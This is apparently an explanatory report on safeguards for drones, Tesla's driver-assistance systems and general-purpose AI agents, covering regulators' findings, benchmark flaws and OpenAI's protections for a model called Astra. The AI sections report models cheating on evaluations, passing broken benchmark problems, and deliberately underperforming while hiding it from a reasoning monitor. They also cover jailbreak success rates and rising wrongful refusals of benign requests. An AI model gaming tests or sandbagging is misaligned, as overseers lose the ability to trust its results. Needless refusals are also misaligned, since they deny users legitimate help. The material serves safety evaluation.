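DJI's change did not cause this collision, because it took effect in the United States four days later. The old system was still in place and did not prevent the flight, even though the authorities had restricted the airspace. One possible reason is that the drone was not online before take-off, which it must be to receive a new temporary restriction, but it is not known whether the restriction was on its map.

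The collision also shows a weakness in grading drones by weight. According to Engadget, the drone weighed under 250 g, so in the EU its pilot would not have needed an examination. He would still have broken the rules by losing sight of it and by flying near an emergency response without permission. The weight limits mainly reflect the danger to people on the ground. A 250 g drone at its top permitted speed has about 45 joules of kinetic energy, but it has over 600 joules relative to an aircraft that hits it at 70 m/s. A short compulsory lesson on aircraft and emergencies would make sense even for the smallest class.

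### No clear evidence of effect

DJI wrote in January 2025 that its European changes had brought "no evidence of increased risk", but published no data with the claim. Schulman's posts, as Engadget reports them, contain no figures either. No published comparison of airspace violations or near misses appears to separate the effect of geofencing from other causes.

Even a careful count could easily miss a real effect. Suppose a country records 20 serious near misses in the year before the change and 25 in the year after. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 31% to a rise of about 125%, so the change could have made flying safer or much more dangerous.

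Other rules changed at almost the same time. From January 2024, when DJI's first European update arrived, new drones had to carry a class label to be used in the open category. US enforcement of remote identification began in early 2024. Owners also had to install DJI's update themselves, so the old system did not end everywhere at once. New US restrictions on approving devices that contain certain foreign components took effect on 13 October 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace* (2026).

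Because the European rollout was staggered, researchers could still study the question by comparing France and Germany with countries that kept the blocks until 2025. They could measure violations per flight rather than reports from the public, which rise when drones are in the news. If DJI has the records, it could also publish how many take-offs its system blocked and how many pilots now keep flying after a warning.

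### Part 108 and flights beyond the pilot's sight

In the United States, Part 107 rules require commercial pilots of drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) to hold an FAA certificate and keep the drone in sight, unless the agency grants a waiver. Pilots with a waiver to fly farther often rely on observers along the route, which is expensive for a company that wants to inspect hundreds of miles of power line.

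Part 108 would make such flights routine. Under the FAA's proposal, a company would hold a permit or certificate and appoint a supervisor responsible for its operations, and the staff overseeing the flights would not need individual pilot certificates. Global Aerospace (2026), which insures drone operators, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof from single missions to whole systems. Companies would need measurable, testable equipment for detecting and avoiding other aircraft, and radio links with a defined level of performance. This could be an improvement in one respect, because nobody currently has to measure how reliably a pilot spots an approaching helicopter by eye.

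A company with many flights, like the owner of a fleet of warehouse robots, is more likely than a single pilot to notice rare faults. But certifying the company does not make its staff competent. Someone who oversees many drones may have the same problem as Waymo's remote assistants when several vehicles need help at once, so the company should have to test whether its staff can handle the hour when the most drones need help.

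The EU keeps more of the requirements on individual pilots for flights that need authorisation. The company must assess the risk, but its remote pilots still need training in skills such as managing workload and handing over control. If a drone flies so autonomously that no pilot can intervene, the company must assign the pilot's duties to someone under its own procedures (European Commission).

Part 108, the FAA's drone rule, was still not final on 3 December 2026, four days before Congress's deadline. The FAA proposed it on 7 August 2025, and the White House had been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA had reopened public comment in January because of a dispute over who must give way. Drones must now always give way to aircraft with people on board, but the proposal would let drones take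 priority in some places over aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Owners of older small aircraft would then have to buy a transmitter or avoid drones that are very hard to see from a cockpit.

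## Tesla Autopilot and drivers who stop watching the road

When a driver stops watching the road, carmakers face a choice similar to DJI's between warning a drone pilot and blocking the flight. Engineers class Tesla's Autopilot as "Level 2" automation because it steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it constantly and be ready to take over at once. The driver is still the operator, unlike a passenger in the Cybercab, whose certification NHTSA is auditing.

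Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. Despite FSD's name, both systems are Level 2. Evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

Supervising either of them means watching for rare failures, which Bainbridge thought people do badly. Doctors with years of training still accept wrong advice from AI, and most drivers have never practised supervising a machine. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, argues in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that drivers get worse at supervising a system as it appears more capable. If that is right, improving the software can make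 the driver a weaker safeguard.

### How a car checks its driver

A car can only measure a driver's attention indirectly. The older method uses a sensor in the steering system that detects the small turning force, or torque, of a hand on the wheel, but it does not show where the driver is looking. A cabin camera can follow the driver's face and eyes, which are a better sign of attention, though a person can look at the road and think about something else. Digital Trends reports that the camera has been Tesla's main monitor since 2024, and that Tesla's manual lists conditions in which it does not work.

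When the monitor detects inattention, the car gives increasingly insistent alerts, usually a message on the screen followed by sounds. Tesla records a "strike" against a driver who ignores them, and repeated strikes temporarily lock the driver out of the system. The design therefore combines warning and blocking, which DJI treated as alternatives.

The timing of the first alert is a compromise. At 130 km/h a car travels about 180 metres in five seconds, far enough to reach a stopped vehicle that was barely visible at the start. But an alarm at every glance in the mirror will annoy careful drivers, and some will stop using the system or look for a way round the monitor. Owners have defeated Tesla's monitoring, so a monitor does not guarantee an attentive driver.

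### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA began to investigate Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it had hit stationary emergency vehicles. It closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. In its closing report, NHTSA (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. The agency set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

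| What happened | Crashes | Share | What the driver needed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften the collision | 211 | 45% | Watch the road and brake or steer |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 24% | Notice that Autosteer was off |
| The Tesla left a road with little grip, such as a wet one | 145 | 31% | Avoid using Autopilot there |

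Foreseeable misuse by the driver appears to have played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. This is uncertain because investigators usually have to infer a driver's attention from what the car recorded.

The three groups of crashes require different guardrails. Stronger monitoring might have prevented many of the 211 frontal crashes. A driver who wrongly believes that Autosteer is on may already be watching the road, but needs a clearer signal that it is off. In the third group, drivers used Autopilot in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations, which the car did not enforce.

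NHTSA's central finding was that Autopilot had high control authority, meaning it took on much of the driving, but its controls were too weak to keep drivers attentive. The agency compared Autopilot with rival systems and found that its high authority and the ease of switching it on encouraged drivers to be more confident in it. Lee and See described this mismatch between trust and capability.

Capable automation and a simple driver monitor are not necessarily faults on their own, but they can be a poor match. A system that only nudges the steering keeps the driver busy, so a simple monitor is enough, but a system that drives for an hour without help needs a much better one. No single standard of monitoring therefore suits every car, and a software update that improves the car's driving should lead to a new test of the monitor, even if the monitor itself is unchanged.

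### Miles that nobody can compare

The crash counts do not show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous, because the closing report does not give the number of miles people drove with it. The 467 crashes would amount to one every 2.1 million miles if people drove 1 billion miles in total, but one every 21 million if they drove 10 billion. The counts also cannot include crashes that Autopilot prevented, and they may leave out relevant crashes for which there was insufficient data.

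NHTSA's conclusion therefore rests on the pattern of the crashes and on the comparison with other carmakers' designs. This is reasonable evidence of a defect. If a driver had time to avoid a stopped vehicle and did not react, the design had failed to keep that driver engaged, however many other journeys went well. This evidence does not show how risky an average journey is.

Tesla's cars have driven enough miles to estimate crash rates, and the company has long published figures in which they travel several times as far between crashes with Autopilot on as with it off. Differences in where people use Autopilot can distort this comparison. Suppose drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and three on city streets, and a driver-assistance system changes neither rate. If 90% of assisted driving is on motorways, the rate with the system is 1.2 crashes per million miles. If only 40%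 of other driving is on motorways, the rate without it is 2.2. The system appears to cut crashes by 45% even though it has no effect. A fair comparison would need similar roads, weather, cars and drivers on both sides.

Outsiders cannot easily make that comparison. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three cases found in federal records, but parts of those records are redacted. ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* notes that a Reuters investigation in May 2026, based partly on interviews with nine people who had labelled Tesla's driving data, raised new questions about the company's safety claims.

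### The recall and the inquiry into its remedy

On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all of its cars on US roads. Tesla acknowledged in the filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, but said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management. A company can legally carry out a recall without accepting the regulator's reasoning, but Tesla's two positions leave it unclear what problem it thought it was solving.

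The remedy was an over-the-air software update. It made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when the driver switched on Autosteer, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. It also made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. This could help drivers who are confused about whether Autosteer is active, which was the problem in the group of 111 crashes. But NHTSA had named ease of engagement as one reason drivers trusted Autopilot too much, so the change could also make the frontal crashes more likely.

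Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that a software-only fix would do fairly little and that the recall left much of the responsibility with drivers. A software update also cannot add a camera to an older car that lacks one.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on the day it closed the main investigation. By then it knew of 20 crashes of the three types in cars that already had the update, and its preliminary tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it (NHTSA, 2024). Such a safeguard mainly protects people who are already careful. The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had released other relevant updates outside the recall.

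The 20 crashes are hard to interpret without mileage. If the same cars would have had 30 such crashes over the same distance without the update, the remedy would have cut crashes by a third, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 59% fewer crashes to 3% more. To decide whether the remedy worked, NHTSA would need a longer period and a good estimate of how many crashes to expect without the update. A high completion rate would not show that the remedy worked, because it counts only the cars that received the update. The inquiry still appears to be open. A Digital Trends timeline from October 2026 lists its opening but gives no result.

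Teslas in Europe were not subject to the same recall. Reuters reported in *Dutch vehicle authority RDW says no Tesla recall planned in Europe* (2023) that cars there followed United Nations rules, with different monitoring and different warnings to drivers who misused the system.

### Writing a safeguard so that someone can test it

"Keep the driver engaged" is too vague to check. IIHS, the insurer-funded institute that counted Waymo's crashes, has turned it into a list of features and rates cars against them:

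| Area | What IIHS looks for |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | The car checks both where the driver is looking and whether their hands are on the wheel or ready to take it |
| Reminders | Several kinds of alert, which escalate quickly |
| Emergency procedure | If the driver still does not respond, the car slows down, calls for help and keeps the system off for the rest of the trip |
| Involvement | The driver starts or confirms lane changes, and the car does not pull away by itself after a long stop |
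| Other safety features | The system will not work with the seat belt unfastened or automatic emergency braking switched off |

In its first ratings, in March 2024, IIHS assessed 14 systems and rated none "good", one "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor". Autopilot and the version of FSD then on sale were both rated "poor", with software that predated the recall. Weak controls were therefore common in the industry, although NHTSA considered Tesla's combination of weak controls and high authority unusual.

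The IIHS criteria are especially useful because anyone with a car and a test track can apply them. They measure whether a car has the safeguards and how those safeguards respond, which does not by itself show that cars with better ratings crash less. A carmaker could also design for the listed tests and neglect other kinds of inattention.

UN Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, sets legal requirements for driver control assistance systems. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, summarises the definition as systems that assist with controlling the car on a sustained basis without taking over the whole driving task. The driver has to monitor the surroundings and intervene when necessary. The car must monitor the driver's engagement and escalate its warnings, starting when the driver has looked away from the road for about five seconds. Manufacturers must also guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse and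 not mislead customers about what a system can do.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken. A camera may work as designed and still misread a scene, or a driver may misunderstand what the car will do. The standard requires the maker to list such scenarios, including foreseeable misuse, judge which could cause harm, change the design, and test it again. The maker must then search for dangerous scenarios that were not on the list. The standard leaves the acceptance threshold to the maker.

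ISO 21448 excludes deliberate abuse of a feature, but with Level 2 systems it is hard to separate abuse from foreseeable misuse. A tired commuter who dozes off is clearly a case of foreseeable misuse. Deliberately defeating the driver monitor is also foreseeable because, like taping the sensor on the warehouse robot, it is well reported. It therefore belongs on the list, even though a maker could argue that the standard excludes it as abuse.

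These three texts concern the car and its maker. A fuller test would measure whether the driver and car together avoid a crash. Suppose 200 ordinary owners, each with at least three months' experience of the system, drive a long simulated route on which the car once fails to brake for a parked police car. If 190 of them brake or steer in time, the success rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97%. The owners need the three months' experience because new users tend to be wary. Even this test would make the system look safer than it is, since people who know they are in an experiment pay more attention than they do in everyday driving.

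### Full Self-Driving and sleeping drivers

NHTSA's largest open investigation of FSD examines whether the system detects when glare, dust or other airborne obstructions have reduced its vision, and whether it warns the driver in time. In March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis that covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott, in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports 62 complaints by early December 2025.

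Both investigations affect what Tesla can fairly expect of a driver, though neither is chiefly about misuse. Someone who supervises a machine needs to know when it is near its limits. If the car gives no sign that dust has obscured a camera's view, even an attentive driver has less time to react. According to Ott, many drivers who were in accidents said their cars gave no warning before behaving erratically.

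The evidence on misuse of FSD is more anecdotal. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited the videos in a September letter to the transport secretary, asking whether NHTSA had tested the monitor when the camera has a poor view of the driver. Some of the videos could be staged, and 43 videos from among millions of cars can't show how often this happens. But if even a few are genuine, the monitor sometimes fails when the driver is asleep, which is when it matters most.

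Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) quotes his view that this raises a different safety question from the camera. A drowsy driver should stop and rest. Drivers who follow the prompt and switch on the system have to supervise it when they are least able to. Tesla could reply that a drowsy driver is safer with assistance than without, and only a trial could show which effect is larger.

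In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, past cones and flares, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends writes that the driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

Tesla's public messages about supervision have been inconsistent, and drivers will not learn what the system requires of them if the chief executive contradicts the manual. The company says drivers must be fully attentive, but in December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, answered a question about texting while using FSD by posting "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting at the wheel is illegal in almost every US state. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that NHTSA has asked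 Tesla to explain the post and several marketing claims.

### The Benavides verdict

Tesla's main defence, to both regulators and juries, is that the driver is responsible. In April 2019 a man was driving a Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese account of the case.

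A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In November, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla, in its latest filing, argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect. At the trial, Tesla also pointed out that the driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. Benavides's family and her boyfriend reply that the jury heard enough evidence that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety, and that defects contributed to the crash.

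A manufacturers' association says the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless behaviour. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia say that very large punitive damages discourage useful innovation. They want the court at least to limit them to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total award from about $243 million to about $172 million. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

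There is little doubt that the driver was at fault, and by the jury's figures Tesla bore less than half of the responsibility. But a design can be inadequate even when the driver is reckless. If carmakers can foresee that some drivers will reach for a phone, they can consider what the car should do when that happens. Manufacturers reasonably argue that their duty to plan for such misuse needs a limit, because no design can stop every reckless act. A manufacturer that meets a published standard for driver monitoring should have a stronger defence than one that does not. The United States has no binding federal standard of this kind, so juries have to decide case by case what was reasonable.

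Criminal law still focuses on the driver. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, reportedly with a driver-assistance system in use. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) counts it among nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes that NHTSA has opened since 2016. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter (Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*). A case like this can become a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense if the inquiry stops at the driver, though it is too early to assume that the system contributed, because the data are not yet public.

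### European approval and a confidential file

In Europe, an authority must approve a driver-assistance system before drivers can use it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026 after about 18 months of work. EVwire lists more than 3,000 hours of the authority's own testing, over 1,000 test runs, and data from 1.8 million km of driving in Europe. Tesla North's *How Dutch Regulators Proved Tesla FSD Was Safe Before European Approval* (2026) reports that RDW's experts also checked Tesla's statistics, which compared test cars with recent Teslas that did not use the system. RDW scrutinized the system much more than any US agency did before its release.

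The European version does not meet every paragraph of Regulation 171. EU law allows exemptions for new technology, and Tesla's *Article 39* page lists the ones it requested. On motorways, these include letting the car start manoeuvres by itself and dropping the reminders to hold the wheel as long as the car can monitor the driver visually. Tesla argues that the regulation's limits prevent safe, intuitive actions and discourage people from using a beneficial system. The exemptions make the camera more important, because it replaces the check that the driver is holding the wheel.

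Drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. This is better than no training, but inattentive drivers already know they must watch the road. Traficom, the Finnish regulator, says the system manages risk primarily through the driver's active monitoring and intervention. The approval is therefore justified only to the extent that evidence shows drivers do monitor the system.

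That evidence is not public. Tesla asked in 2024 for the assessment to be confidential, and RDW has released no data that explain its decision. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, as saying, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." Keeping some details secret is reasonable, since a full description of the monitor could help people defeat it, but that reason does not apply to results such as the share of inattentive drivers the monitor detected.

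RDW's public claims are also narrower than they first appear. It says that correct use of the system contributes to road safety, but incorrect use is the main worry. In April it called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems because of its strict monitoring, according to the statement in Blik op Nieuws' *RDW staat 'zelfrijdende' Tesla toe op Nederlandse wegen*. It later described the system as "at least as safe". Neither time did it compare the system with an ordinary attentive driver in a car with automatic emergency braking. ETSC wants that comparison because EU law already requires such crash-avoidance technology. It says that independent research has found no further benefit from this kind of assisted driving.

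By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km (15 million miles) with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW figures in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. At the US death rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.16 deaths over that distance, so a record without deaths is almost no evidence of safety. They would also have about 11 reported injuries, so a record without injuries would be informative, but RDW has not said what makes an incident relevant. The average car had covered only 600 km with the system, which is too little for most drivers to become complacent. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and those reports will become more useful as drivers gain experience.

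Objections from other countries have already led to changes in the system. Swedish officials were surprised that drivers could set it to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. After an agreement between Tesla and Germany, RDW approved a 10% cap and a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, on 3 November (Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026)). On 16 November it approved stricter monitoring, according to Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*. The car now warns inattentive drivers earlier, can record a full strike if they look away during a manoeuvre, and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. These changes are sensible, but they suggest that the version approved in April could have been better.

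Twelve EU countries had allowed the system by late November. A committee of all 27 may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026 (ETSC's *Q&A* (2026)). Approval needs at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population, and Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the twelve have 28.6%. Germany supports approval, while France says it will not authorise the system as it stands. The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes first, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026). If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months, and the national approvals based on it would end too.

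## General-purpose AI agents and restricted access to dangerous abilities

Unlike a car, a general-purpose AI agent has no single purpose known to its maker. It is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through many steps towards whatever goal its user gives it. Different users may ask the same agent to repair a program or plan a laboratory experiment.

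All three requirements are harder to write down for general-purpose agents. These agents have too many tasks, users and conditions to list in a claim of effectiveness, and no single course could prepare operators for all of them. Foreseeable misuse is also hard to define, because very little falls outside the intended use of a product sold for every kind of computer work. A similar difficulty arises under the EU AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems depend largely on what a system is for.

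Developers have responded by measuring agents' effectiveness on one type of task at a time and by building protections against the misuse of particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers.

### Two coding benchmarks that failed

Much of the published evidence about agents comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can mark. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 problems, each based on a real fault in an open-source program. The model receives a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, and passes if its repair satisfies tests that it cannot see.

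OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026 and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of these, the tests rejected working repairs for lacking details the description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description did not ask for. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full set, so even a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might have scored only about 84%.

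Models had also been trained on some of the answers. The programs and their repairs are public, and many developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, reproduced details of one problem and its repair when given only the problem's reference number. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so nobody can tell from a score of 80% how well a model programs. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

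OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July. Pass rates on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. AI agents working with a human researcher identified 200 broken problems, and software engineers identified 249 in a separate review.

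The best model's pass rate of 80.3% corresponds to 587 problems, but by the lower count only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Tests that were too lax explain some of these passes, but the reviewing agents found this fault in only about 30 problems. In the other cases, the model presumably guessed what the hidden tests required or had memorized it. Benchmark errors like these can affect safety as well as advertising, because OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions about releasing models.

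### Half the time and four times in five

Even a sound benchmark can mislead readers about reliability. Researchers often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used this measure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's 50% horizon on competition mathematics, without written reasoning, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

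Few customers would accept a tool that fails half the time, unless failures were easy to spot. Suppose an agent completes four-hour tasks half the time, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. It would then complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time (odds of four to one). For 95% reliability, tasks could last about 13 minutes, and for 99%, less than two and a half. Real agents may not follow this curve, but an agent's horizon, the longest task it can complete with the required reliability, will always shrink as that requirement rises.

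Allowing repeated attempts raises the measured success rate. On a test of reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of problems at least once in four attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is the right measure for an attacker, who can try again until something works, but a customer who will rely on the first answer needs the single-attempt rate.

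### Evidence from real work

Unpublished tasks are better evidence than published ones because a model cannot have memorised them. OpenAI collected 41 bugs from its own research experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 78% of them. With only 41 bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 88%.

An agent's own behavior can also distort test results. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. Some versions of OpenAI's models worked out how many correct answers there were in a biology test, which OpenAI has since retired, from the name of a setting in the test software. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of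 the deliberate errors. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this covertly.

The strongest evidence would come from trials in real work, like the eye-screening trial in ordinary clinics. AISI has run a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity on common workplace tasks. A trial of agents should also track the quality of the work after delivery. For example, a software company could randomly assign 400 repairs to programmers with or without an agent, and count how many repairs it had to withdraw within three months. If it withdrew 14 of 200 with the agent and 10 of 200 without, the withdrawal rate would be two percentage points higher with the agent, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about three points lower to seven points higher. The company would have to keep counting after it adopted the agent, as the IEEE's recommendation on pooling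 results implies.

### Capability thresholds

To guard against misuse, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous ability and requires stronger safeguards at each level. When a model reaches one of these capability thresholds, its developer has to do more before releasing it, whereas a model that meets an acceptance threshold has passed a test for release.

In computer security, a model is at the "Critical" level if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits (programs that take advantage of the flaws), or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that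 Astra was its first model to reach this level.

Astra broke into a widely used browser and gained full control of an operating system in laboratory tests where experts supervised but gave no ideas. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break any fully hardened target. Experts can interpret words in the definition such as "many" and "hardened" differently, so the decision was partly a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

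Whether a model reaches OpenAI's biological thresholds can depend on how the tests are scored. The "High" level means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On one multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. This sets an upper limit on what the model knows, which is sensible because an attacker may get around the refusals. Astra exceeded the threshold on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treats it as High. It was below the thresholds on four tests for the Critical level in biology, although OpenAI admits that it was difficult to set a threshold for three of them.

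### Layers of protection

OpenAI protects Astra with several layers:

- **Refusals.** Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round this training, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.
- **Classifiers.** A fast program checks whether a conversation concerns biology or computer security. If it does, a slower one decides whether to block the answer. For higher-risk uses, another classifier watches patterns inside the model and can pause an answer while a separate check examines it.
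- **Account monitoring.** OpenAI looks for repeated attempts and for harmless-looking steps that add up to an attack. It can apply stricter refusals to an account, suspend it or ban it.
- **Vetted access.** Organisations and individuals can apply for permission to do more sensitive work.

Each layer compensates for weaknesses in the others. If 8.5% of jailbreaks get past the model's refusals, an attacker who tries 20 different jailbreaks has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. A classifier that misses one harmful answer in ten would reduce this to about 16%, but only if it makes different mistakes from the model. OpenAI trains the two separately in biology for this reason. Account monitoring can also detect the pattern that 20 attempts make.

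Vetted access makes the largest difference to what a user can do. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version of Astra can review and repair code but refuses to build proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such exploits with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the programme for approved defenders. For authorised mock attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests.

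OpenAI has a similar programme for the life sciences. Ordinary users cannot get help with some laboratory work that has both medical and military uses, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. Vetted organisations can receive more help, but OpenAI keeps monitoring them and still blocks the most dangerous requests.

### How to check a safeguard

AISI evaluates safeguards as well as abilities. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. The accompanying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case for such safeguards.

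For Astra, such a plan would have to specify which attacks the safeguards must prevent and how skilled the attackers are. It would also need evidence from people who try to get past the safeguards, and a way to find new weaknesses after release. It should also set out in advance what result would delay the launch.

Outside experts tested several parts of Astra's protection. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, measured both kinds of error:

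| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and it did | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests that the model wrongly refused | 1.0% | 4.7% |

The safeguards became stricter, and the rate of wrongful refusal rose almost fivefold. A developer that reported only the first row could improve its result by making its system refuse every request.

Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks. OpenAI gave them more information than an ordinary attacker would have, including which layer had blocked a request. A jailbreak counted as serious only if it opened up forbidden tasks and left the model competent enough to do them. The companies found no serious jailbreaks. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI says it has added protections against them.

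A failed search for jailbreaks is weak evidence that a system would withstand a more persistent attacker. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. It aims to make them take a lot of time and resources to find, so the effort testers needed is a more useful result than a pass or fail.

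### Why most flagged requests are innocent

Serious misuse is rare, so most of the requests that even a good filter blocks are harmless, just as most of the warehouse robot's stops were false alarms. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests about biology, and 100 of them are harmful. A filter with the error rates that SecureBio measured for Astra would block 83 of the harmful requests and about 47,000 harmless ones. A second, slower check of the blocked requests might then keep the block on 90% of the harmful ones and only 1% of the harmless ones.

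| | Harmful | Innocent | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Stopped by the filter | 83 | 46,995 | 0.2% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 75 | 470 | 14% |

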